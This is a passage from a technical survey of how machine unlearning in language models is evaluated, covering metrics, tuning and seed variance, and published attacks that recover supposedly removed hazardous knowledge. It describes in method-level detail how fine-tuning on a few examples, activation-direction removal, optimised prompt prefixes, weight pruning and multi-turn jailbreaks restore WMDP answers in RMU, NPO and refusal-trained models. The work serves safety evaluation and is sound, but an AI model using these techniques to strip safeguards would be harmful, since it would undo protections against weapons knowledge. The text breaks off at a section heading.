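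TOFU measures forget quality by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained model. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two models' truth ratios on the forget questions and reports the p-value. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and a larger gap gives a lower p-value.

Extraction strength measures how much of the correct answer $y$ a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word:

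$$\mathrm{ES} = 1-\frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k : \text{given the first } k \text{ tokens of } y,\ \text{the model writes the rest}\}.$$

For a 20-token answer, a model that needs the first 5 tokens to complete the rest scores 0.75, and one that needs the first 18 scores 0.1. The score detects a model that fails when given only the question but continues fluently when also given the opening words of the answer.

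None of these formulas settles how low a score should go. Papers usually treat lower forget accuracy as better, but in the main experiments by Khan and colleagues, retrained models still answered 77 to 82 per cent of the forget questions, because they could infer many answers from what else they knew. The researchers therefore measured the distance from the retrained model,

$$D = |\mathrm{FA}-\mathrm{FA}^*| + |\mathrm{RA}-\mathrm{RA}^*|,$$

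where the starred values belong to the retrained model. A model that forgets too much is penalised just like one that forgets too little.

### Testing the metrics on models with known contents

A good metric should at least distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that lacks it. Dorna and colleagues collected 16 metrics in one software package and tested 12 of them this way. They trained 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, half with the facts about 20 TOFU authors and half without.

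The researchers varied the training data so that a metric could not succeed by recognising a format. Of the models trained on the target facts, some learned the original questions and answers, some learned paraphrases and some learned encyclopedia-style biographies. Of the models not trained on those facts, some were trained only on the other authors, some on the same questions with wrong answers and some on biographies of real celebrities. The researchers trained each version at five learning rates and for two lengths of training. They then measured how often a randomly chosen model from the first group scored higher than a randomly chosen model from the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

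They ran two further tests on about 400 unlearned models. In the first, they trained each model on the forget set again for a single pass. If its score rose faster than a retrained model's, the metric had missed knowledge the model still had. In the second, they rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding adds no knowledge, so a higher score afterwards also meant the metric had missed some. They left out models that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness and models that the metric did not count as unlearned.

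| Metric | Separates knowing from ignorant | Holds up under rounding | Holds up under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation (share of answer tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
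| Membership inference (from the loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Truth ratio separated the two groups best but often failed to detect knowledge that returned quickly. Extraction strength did well on all three tests, which is a good reason to prefer it on TOFU, but the results come from one small model and newly taught facts. The first test used models that had never gone through unlearning, so it shows only that a metric can detect that a model was never taught the facts. The 12 metrics did not include forget quality or multiple-choice accuracy, and most claims about weapons knowledge rest on multiple-choice accuracy.

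### How the choice of score reorders the methods

Dorna and colleagues next compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. They scored each one on forgetting, usefulness and privacy. The privacy score measured how closely the model resembled a retrained one under membership inference. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, scored highest at 0.53, followed by RMU at 0.52. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored lowest at 0.009.

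Leaving out privacy moved gradient ascent with a retain term from last place to first, with a score of 0.87, and SimNPO from first to sixth, with 0.49.

The forgetting scores explain the swing. Gradient ascent scored 0.97, while the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, scored only 0.31. A model without that knowledge still gives plausible answers some probability and gets some of the wording right, so 0.31 is the score to expect from it. The harmonic mean of the retrained model's forgetting and usefulness scores is 0.47, so the two-part ranking would have placed it below six of the eight methods, even though it is the model they are meant to imitate.

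The right ranking depends on the claim. For privacy, forgetting too much is a failure, because unnatural behaviour on someone's data reveals that the model was trained on it. For weapons knowledge, forgetting too much does no harm in itself if the model stays useful, so safety researchers could reasonably prefer the second ranking. The first ranking is also flawed, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and usefulness alone, which favoured settings that forget too much. They left out the privacy scores because those require a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. With gentler settings, gradient ascent might not have come last.

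### The learning rate as a dose

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights, and Khan and colleagues compare it to a dose. They applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates to three image-and-text models, which gave 234 unlearned models across two sets of questions. At the lowest rate, most methods barely changed the model. At the highest rate, ten times the lowest, most methods pushed forget accuracy far below the retrained model's and also ruined retain accuracy.

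At low rates on the main model, ranking the methods by forget accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by distance from the retrained model, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.96 on the two benchmarks. At the highest rate, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.87. The method that trains the model on random wrong answers had the lowest forget accuracy at every rate, so it seemed to forget best, but at the highest rate it was the farthest from the retrained model. Its distance on one benchmark was 1.49, out of a possible 1.77.

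The method closest to the retrained model also changed with the learning rate. At the highest rate it was further training on only the retain set. At the middle rate it was gradient ascent with a retain term, and at the lowest it was SalUn, which alters only the weights that matter most to the forget set (on one benchmark it tied with training on wrong answers). A study that tested a single rate could have ranked any of the three first. Giving every method the same learning rate can make the comparison unfair, because that rate can be too low for one method and too high for another. Khan and colleagues cite another 2026 study, GEMMU, in which the top-ranked method also changed when the methods shared learning rates.

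The study also compared the unlearned models with the original model, which had undergone no unlearning. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept a retain accuracy of at least 70 per cent, 132 were closer than the original to the retrained model's accuracy scores, but 159 were farther than the original from its internal activations. Some of this may be because larger edits move activations more in any direction, and the result comes from models that all learned the material in a short extra round of training. Still, a small $D$ is weak evidence that an unlearned model resembles a retrained one internally.

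The same study shows why the original and retrained models' scores on a benchmark need to be far apart. On one benchmark of questions about invented people, the original model correctly answered 18.9 per cent of the forget questions and the retrained model 6.2 per cent, a gap of 12.7 points. With 100 questions, the sampling error of a difference between two accuracies is 4 or 5 points. Differences between methods within that gap would mostly be noise, and Khan and colleagues dropped the benchmark.

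### Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting

Every method trades forgetting against usefulness. If researchers train longer, raise the learning rate or give the retain term less weight, the model forgets more of the target material but also loses more of its other knowledge and abilities. Each method therefore has a curve of possible results, and papers often report only one point on it. If one method forgets more and the other preserves more, we can't tell from those two points which is better. A fairer test compares how much the methods forget at the same level of usefulness, or how useful they leave the model at the same level of forgetting.

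Xiao and colleagues tested minor component unlearning (MCU), their addition to existing methods, by training the unlearned model on four-fifths of the forget set and measuring accuracy on the remaining fifth. MCU removes the main directions of variation from the model's activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the changes go into directions that further training restores more slowly.

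In the main results for computer security questions from WMDP, the forget accuracy of the strongest version without MCU rose from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent after the attack, a gain of 17.0 points. With MCU, it rose from 25.9 to 31.6, a gain of 5.7. Because a model that starts lower has more room to rise, the researchers also saved both models after every pass through the data, attacked each saved copy, and compared a pair that had almost equal forget accuracy before the attack and similar performance on ordinary text. In that pair, the model without MCU rose from 23.6 to 38.9 per cent, and the model with MCU rose from 23.9 to 32.6. The difference between the two gains shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6, so over two-fifths of MCU's original advantage had come from the unequal starting points. On biology questions, the advantage was 4.0 points in both comparisons.

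This is the right method, and the result favours MCU, but the samples are small. The held-out fifth contains roughly 41 questions on computer security and 29 on biology, so 4 points on biology is little more than one question.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers who propose a method usually try many settings for it. If they run an older method once, at the default settings in its published code, the comparison favours the new method even when the two are equally good.

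Suppose that both methods have the same average score and that their scores vary from setting to setting with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the settings are independent, the expected best of $n$ settings is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + 3e_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $e_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For one draw $e_n$ is 0, for 5 it is about 1.16, and for 20 it is about 1.87. Trying 20 settings of the new method and one of the old gives the new one an expected lead of $3 \times 1.87 \approx 5.6$ points. If the rival gets 5 tries, the lead drops to about 2.1, and with 20 tries each it disappears. In practice neighbouring settings give similar scores, so 20 tries are worth somewhat fewer than 20 independent draws.

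Repeating runs can't replace equal tuning. If the 3-point variation comes from luck, such as a favourable random seed, the lead will vanish when somebody repeats the winning run. But if some settings are better than others, the lead will survive any number of repeats, even though it comes from tuning that would have helped the rival as much. Attacks also look weaker than they are when nobody tunes them.

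Default settings also transfer poorly between benchmarks. According to the overview by Fan and colleagues, the paper that introduced NPO tested it only on TOFU, and the one that introduced RMU tested it only on WMDP. Anyone who compares the two must therefore run at least one of them on a benchmark for which its inventors published no settings.

Settings may not carry over even between two versions of the same code. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found that the reference code for SSD, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, averaged gradients before squaring them instead of squaring them first. When they corrected the mistake but kept the old settings, the average variance in forget accuracy between trained models rose from about 0.1 to 455 (a standard deviation of 21 points)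 on the task of removing a whole class of images. Lanyon and colleagues note that the corrected version needs its own tuning. Without it, the corrected version would be a badly configured baseline that other methods could beat too easily.

There are hints that some older methods catch up when they get equal treatment, as one would expect. Dorna and colleagues tried between 20 and 27 settings for each of eight methods. On TOFU, RMU finished within 0.01 of the winner, although it was built for another benchmark. It was far ahead of the newer AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers and scored 0.15. But they report no score for RMU without tuning, and AltPO was ahead of RMU when they left privacy out of the score.

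An appendix to the paper by Xiao and colleagues contains a closer case. It compares MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older addition that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. SAM did better on computer security. With the same underlying method, accuracy after relearning was 28.5 per cent with SAM and 31.6 with MCU, and SAM's MMLU score was slightly higher. MCU did better on biology (26.4 against 31.4) and on the dates of historical events (30.9 against 36.9). The main text describes SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent, which is fair across all three datasets, but the main table does not show that SAM did better on one of them.

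Xiao and colleagues chose among seven values for the number of directions that MCU removes, judging by accuracy after relearning, where lower is better. That choice can't explain MCU's advantage on computer security over the version with neither addition, because all five values they report gave accuracies between 31.3 and 33.3 per cent, well below that version's 37.2. The choice did matter on biology, where removing two directions gave 36.7 per cent, worse than the 29.7 without MCU, while removing four or more gave 24 to 26. Another laboratory that ran MCU on biology with two directions would conclude that it makes unlearning less resistant to relearning.

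Neither case proves that tuning an old method can erase a new method's published lead. Proving that would require comparing the new method with the same old method before and after tuning. The choice of baselines also matters, because a simple name filter or classifier can perform as well as methods that change the model's weights on some benchmarks.

### Random seeds

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. The training seed fixes the original model's initial weights and the order of its data, and the unlearning seed fixes the random choices during unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues describe a common practice of training one model and then running unlearning on it several times with different unlearning seeds.

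They trained image classifiers with 75 different training seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. Let $I$ be the number of trained models and $J$ the number of unlearning runs on each. The variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ is the variance that comes from the trained model and $\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2$ the variance that comes from unlearning. Extra unlearning runs reduce only the second term.

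UNSIR uses artificial noise to damage a model's performance on one class, then repairs its performance on the rest. Its forget accuracy had an average variance of 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. With one trained model and ten unlearning runs, the standard deviation of the mean forget accuracy is 6.4 points, and a million runs would only reduce it to 6.2. Spreading the ten runs across ten trained models reduces it to 2.5.

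The number of seeds needed depends on the unlearning method and the task. To estimate forget accuracy to within an interval 2 points wide when removing a whole class, UNSIR would need an average of 184 trained models and the Bad Teacher method would need 12. Training on random labels would need only one, because it brought forget accuracy to practically the same value every time. For removing part of a class, the random-label method needed 56.

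The evidence for language models is thinner. Lanyon and colleagues trained five versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU and made each forget two authors. With gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the whole possible range of forget quality and usefulness. Each model took about ten minutes to train, so researchers using TOFU at this size can easily train several. For WMDP, where retraining isn't feasible, researchers can instead test a method on several public models.

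*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest spreads. It tested methods on photographs of celebrities with ten seeds and measured how far each unlearned model's forget accuracy was from the retrained model's. The average difference was −49 points for random labels on one type of network, with a standard deviation of 34, and −55 points for SSD on another, with a standard deviation of 38. With this much variation, a single run could have given a very different result from the average.

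However, both figures come from an extreme task. The forget set was a random 0.1 per cent of the training images, at most 18 photographs, so each one accounted for more than 5 points. Each seed also drew a new set, which added variation. When Andreou and colleagues removed all the pictures of one person, no method's standard deviation in forget accuracy exceeded 6.3 points. An error bar of 30 points is therefore not typical, but the warning is still useful because small forget sets are common in unlearning.

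### When a method cannot match retraining

Some methods cannot reliably match a retrained model, appealing as that standard is. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what they call local methods, which use only the model's weights and its gradients on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local when they have no retain term. Developers now train language models in stages, for instance on general text, then on instructions, then on safety examples. Models trained on the same datasets in different orders end up with different weights, and a local method has no record of the order.

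Yu and colleagues proved their result for linear regression with more weights than data points. Many different weights then fit the data equally well, and the order of training affects which ones the model ends up with. Suppose that two models learned the same two datasets in opposite orders, and let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between their weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same $k$ forget examples, with inputs $X$ and step size $\eta$. After $t$ steps the difference is

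$$\Delta_t = \left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0,$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the difference by more than one in every direction that the forget examples cover and leaves the other directions alone. If the factor is 1.1, a difference grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. The two models' predictions drift apart exponentially, so they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

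Using a separate retrained model as the reference for each order of training helps only for a limited number of steps. The gap between two such references is fixed, while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so after enough steps at least one unlearned model must fail to match its reference.

Real unlearning stops early, before the model becomes unusable, so Yu and colleagues also tested whether the order in which a model learned its data affects unlearning within a few steps. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, one of which contained refusals to unsafe requests, and varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last. Then they tried to unlearn the refusals with one pass of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 if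 the model had learned them first and by 0.18 if it had learned them last. Refusals learned last were the hardest to remove in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics also differed by more than 20 points between orders.

The theorem does not cover methods that use retain data, prepare for deletion during training or come with formal guarantees. It therefore doesn't settle whether RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, or NPO in the form that Dorna and colleagues tested comes close to retraining. A safety argument about weapons knowledge only requires that the model lack the relevant ability, whether or not it matches a retrained model.

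The finding about order may matter more for benchmarks. Models tested on TOFU learn about its invented authors in the last round of training before unlearning, and Yu and colleagues found that material learned last was the hardest to remove. Models learn the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP long before unlearning, during ordinary training. If the pattern holds for other methods, the settings and rankings found on TOFU may not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

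## Testing whether the knowledge is still in the model

A model that scores 30 per cent on WMDP may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or it may still have it but be unable to use it. To find out which, researchers read or change the model's weights and activations and try to recover the answers. RMU is a good example because its developers published an unlearned model and other researchers began attacking it the same year.

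### What RMU's developers claimed and tested

On the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and on its computer security questions from 44.0 to 28.2, while MMLU fell by only one point, to 57.1. SCRUB, the best of three older methods on biology, lowered biology accuracy only to 43.8 per cent and reduced MMLU by seven points. Li and colleagues searched over settings for all three older methods, so the comparison was reasonably fair, although two of the three came from image classification.

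"The WMDP Benchmark" assumes an attacker who sends prompts to a closed model and sees only its answers and the probabilities of its output tokens. It calls RMU robust because neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks recovered the knowledge. The probes were trained on half of the WMDP questions and tested on the other half, at every layer. The adversarial attack, GCG, was tried on one question from each of two subjects and failed to extract either answer from the RMU model.

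Other parts of the same paper are more cautious. Li and colleagues had replaced their earlier method, CUT, with RMU after finding that the effect came from making the activations larger, and that steering them towards a "novice" direction added nothing. Because the method changes only three layers, they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix they trained an unlearned model further on the computer security texts from the forget set, and its accuracy on the computer security questions came back. They concluded that the method does not protect open-weight models against this, and asked others to work on the problem. (They ran this experiment with CUT.)

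In the main text, Li and colleagues exclude further training from their threat model because the provider of a closed model can always apply unlearning last. For open-weight models, they claim only that unlearning would stop people from misusing a model "out of the box". Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights is ignoring its appendix. But the appendix doesn't prove that the knowledge stayed in the weights either. The extra training used the forget set, which covers the subject of the questions, so it may have taught the model the material again.

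### Attacks with access to the weights

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki, Wei and colleagues, largely avoids this ambiguity. They count unlearning as failed if any method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data with little or no information about the questions. Their attacker can read and change the model's weights and activations and also has the original model or a close equivalent. They acknowledge that this access goes beyond RMU's threat model. They wanted to find out whether the knowledge had been removed from the weights, a question that matters more as open-weight models become more powerful.

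Łucki and colleagues compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. They used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released and trained the other two themselves, on 10,000 multiple-choice questions that a version of GPT-4 wrote from WMDP's biology papers, mixed with harmless material. One was trained using NPO with a retain term. The other had ordinary safety training, which used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make it prefer a refusal to the correct answer on hazardous questions. The safety-trained model is the important comparison because the case for unlearning depends on it being harder to bypass than refusals. They took each model's most probable option letter as its answer, so the test could detect knowledge even in a model that would refuse in conversation.

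The recovery fraction measures how much of the lost accuracy a test brings back:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{A_{\text{after the test}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the same questions. It is 0 if nothing comes back and 1 if the model returns to its original score. The original Zephyr scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP biology and the RMU model 29.9. After training on five examples from the forget set, the RMU model scored 62.4, so its recovery fraction is $32.5/34.5$, or about 94 per cent. The table gives the accuracy after each kind of test, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

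| Test on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | Safety training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Training on five forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
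| Deleting 1 to 2.4 per cent of the weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |

Five examples cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the model. Łucki and colleagues also trained on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous topics by design. Scores rose to 61.6 per cent for RMU, 52.7 for NPO and 57.0 for the safety-trained model, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

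The test that removes a direction is even better evidence because it involves no training. For each layer, the researchers found the average difference between the activations of the original and unlearned models, and cancelled that component while the unlearned model ran. This restored RMU's original score. The correction is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. An attacker who already had the original model would not need to repair the unlearned one, so this version is mainly useful as a measurement. When the researchers estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, RMU still reached 52.5 to 54.6 per cent, but lost a few points on MMLU.

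Reading the intermediate layers recovered almost nothing from models unlearned with RMU, which matches the probe results in the original paper. Li and colleagues took those results as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. But a probe on the later layers reads activations that RMU has already corrupted, so the facts can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations.

GCG had failed for a similar reason. RMU's noise affects everything after a hazardous term, so it defeats an attack that adds text at the end of the prompt. Łucki and colleagues put the added text at the beginning and changed what the search optimised. A prefix found by searching on six questions raised the RMU model's accuracy across the biology questions from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent. Adapting the attack to the model also helped when the researchers altered the spelling of the questions. Random changes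 hardly helped, but when the researchers used the model's activations to choose where to make them, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions.

These results are less alarming for closed models than the percentages make them look. The attacker changes only the prompt, but finding the prefixes required access to the model's internals. The prefixes also did more to restore multiple-choice accuracy than useful conversation. With a prefix, the RMU model answered WMDP questions fluently, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

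### How far the conclusion holds for each method

Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods, like safety training, mostly obscure knowledge. Their evidence is strong for RMU. In four of the five tests, RMU models recovered more of their lost accuracy than safety-trained models did. The exception was the test that only reads activations. RMU did no better when they repeated the experiments with the questions formatted as a chat. Training on five examples then recovered 90 per cent of the loss for RMU and 92 per cent for safety training.

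The NPO model recovered fully after 1,000 harmless examples, so it had also kept the knowledge in some form. But NPO took more effort to undo, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. General damage to the model may explain some of the difference, since NPO lowered its MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1. But damage can't explain all of it, because the safety-trained model had fallen even further, to 49.7, and still recovered 81 per cent.

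NPO may also have faced weaker attacks. Łucki and colleagues adapted the prefix search to RMU's noise in several ways but made no comparable changes for NPO. They also tried only a limited range of settings when training the NPO and safety-trained models. Differences between the table's columns therefore partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each method and attack.

NPO's advantage over safety training did not appear in computer security, where training on five forget-set examples recovered 94 per cent of the lost accuracy for RMU, 74 per cent for NPO and 71 per cent for safety training. These fractions are less precise than the biology ones because unlearning had lowered accuracy by only 9 to 15 points, so one point of accuracy changes the fraction by 7 to 11 percentage points. NPO may remove knowledge more deeply, but the evidence for this comes from one subject, one model and one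 team's version of the method.

An early version of the safety-trained model also scored very differently depending on the format of the test. Łucki and colleagues had trained it only on chat-formatted prompts, and it scored 28.7 per cent on biology in that format and 46.8 per cent without it. Anyone who tested it only in the chat format would have thought the knowledge was almost gone. The researchers trained the final version on a mix of both formats.

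### Training on some facts and testing on others

Unlike the appendix experiment by Li and colleagues, a test with five or ten examples teaches the model almost nothing new, but it may be too weak to bring out well-hidden knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used hundreds of examples without giving away the answers. They chose facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest.

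They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights of a model trained in a world where $Y$ is true, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who examined the unlearned weights by any means whatever would learn nothing about which year is right. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

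Deeb and Roger split the facts into five parts of 157, applied unlearning to all five, then trained the unlearned model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, training on 628 of them should also restore its answers about the other 157, but if unlearning erased the facts, the model should still be guessing about those 157. They ran the test twice with different held-out parts and tried several learning rates, which makes the attack much stronger than one run at default settings.

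Three of their datasets contain facts the model learned in its ordinary training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects grouped so that the groups share little, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. A fourth contains invented people's birthdays, which they first had to teach the model. They tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In the main results, they counted only unlearned models that kept at least 95 per cent of their retain accuracy.

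For facts from ordinary training, all three methods had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. Deeb and Roger define this rate as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies on the held-out facts. Giving the original model the same retraining is sensible, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score by itself. But the rate is not on the same scale as the recovery fraction, since it also counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25 per cent by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 42 per cent and not zero. A rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 52.8. Measured from the guessing level, that is 79 per cent of the original model's advantage. Dividing accuracies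 in the same way in the biology table above would give 97 per cent for RMU and 74 for NPO, where the recovery fractions are 94 and 51.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack could miss knowledge that was still in a model. They taught a model birthdays while holding the upper half of its layers fixed, then applied unlearning only to the upper half, so the facts had to remain in the lower half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, then returned to 83 per cent after the attack. To check whether the attack itself could teach the facts, they ran it on a model that had never been trained on the birthdays. The best score was 31.2 per cent, a little above guessing.

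The recovery was not due to weak unlearning. On the dataset of years, the researchers increased the strength of RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25 per cent, and the attack still recovered most of the forgotten facts. They also ran the attack on the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Two outside teams have therefore reached the same result on that model using different kinds of test.

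The invented birthdays were an exception. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers were below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25 per cent, so these two methods seem to have removed most of what they targeted. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are relatively superficial and easier to erase, though they tested only one such dataset. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors in the same way, so a method that withstands relearning on TOFU may still fail on knowledge from ordinary training. Yu and colleagues found that material learned last was the hardest to remove, which seems to conflict with Deeb and Roger's suspicion, but they measured how far unlearning suppressed a behaviour, not how much of it returned.

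The design works only for separate facts, because nobody can split an ability such as programming into independent parts. A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because facts that a method hid one by one, rather than removed, might not come back either.

### Later tests of RMU and its successors

The 2024 experiments by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger mostly concern open weights, but RMU has also failed under something close to its original threat model. Nathaniel Li, the first author of the RMU paper, is also the first author of another 2024 paper that Deeb and Roger cite. In it, people extracted hazardous knowledge from an RMU model with hand-written jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, although the model had resisted many automated attacks.

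Several successors keep RMU's basic idea and change the noise. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which scales the target for each text to the size of the activations that the text produced in the original model, whereas RMU uses one fixed size. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge, and proposes a more selective version. A selective disturbance may spare more harmless knowledge, but it can hide a fact just as a random one can, so these methods need the same relearning tests.

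In 2026, Xiao and colleagues applied Deeb and Roger's test to RMU and several newer methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. For computer security, the attacker could train on roughly 160 questions. MLP Breaking, one of the newer methods, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their old directions instead of using RMU's random target. CIR, which is added to other methods, removes the most common directions from each weight update so that unlearning disturbs less of what the model uses for everything else. MCU, Xiao and colleagues' own addition, works on the activations in a similar way. The original model scored 57.6 per cent on the computer security questions and 65.1 per cent on MMLU.

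| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 87% | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 76% | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 45% | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45% | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18% | 64.7 |

Plain RMU did about as badly as in 2024. Its recovery fraction on biology was lower, at 62 per cent, but that model had lost almost 20 points on MMLU and may have been too damaged to recover fully. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr, its MMLU score fell by only one point. Either RMU works less well on this Llama model or Xiao and colleagues found poorer settings for it.

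The newer combinations resisted relearning much better and did almost no general damage. MCU alone added little to RMU, and most of its benefit appeared only when it was combined with CIR. The table also shows that the recovery fraction can hide differences in final accuracy. RMU with both additions and MLP Breaking with CIR both have a fraction of 45 per cent, but their accuracies after relearning were 43.3 and 37.2 per cent. MLP Breaking with CIR started below the guessing level of 25 per cent, so part of its recovery was only a return to guessing. An attacker cares about the accuracy after relearning, which was 31.6 per cent for the best combination, not far above chance. That figure comes from a small set of questions, in a test run by the people who proposed MCU.

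## What recovered knowledge does and does not prove

A model may answer correctly after an attack even if unlearning had removed the knowledge, though attack papers usually treat a recovered answer as proof that the knowledge never left. The test may have taught the model the answer, through training examples or through the prompt. Practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score without adding any facts about the target. Further training may also repair general damage caused by unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case in which relearning partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restoring the targeted knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that such problems undermine many published attacks. They are right about some of those attacks, but their best-known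 argument, about information hidden in prompts, is weaker than it first appears.

### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors, ten for each. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy rose on the questions left out of training. An unlearned model that improved in the same way would appear to have retained the answers after unlearning.

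They attribute the gain to regularities across the benchmark, arguing that each question concerns a different person. But the benchmark has ten questions per author, so that holds only if the split kept each author's questions together. If the 500 training questions were drawn at random from the 2,000, about 94 per cent of the authors would appear in the training data, and a fact about an author's birthplace can help with a question about their books. Practice with the format may also have helped. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but under any of these explanations a relearning test needs a baseline from a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger ran one for their invented birthdays and found almost no gain, so the size of the problem depends on the dataset.

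Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer case. A soft token is a list of numbers given to the model in place of the numbers that represent a word. It doesn't have to match any real word, and the attacker adjusts it until the model writes a chosen text. Versions of Llama 2, each treated with one of seven unlearning methods, needed on average between 3.06 and 3.40 soft tokens to produce the forgotten TOFU answers. A version never trained on TOFU needed 3.07.

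Chen and colleagues also made models write random strings, which no model could have memorised. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters. Those characters contain about 980 bits of information, whereas an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15. The attack can't distinguish a model that knows an answer from one that doesn't, because the attacker has to give the search the exact answer in advance.

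### Could a prompt have contained the answers?

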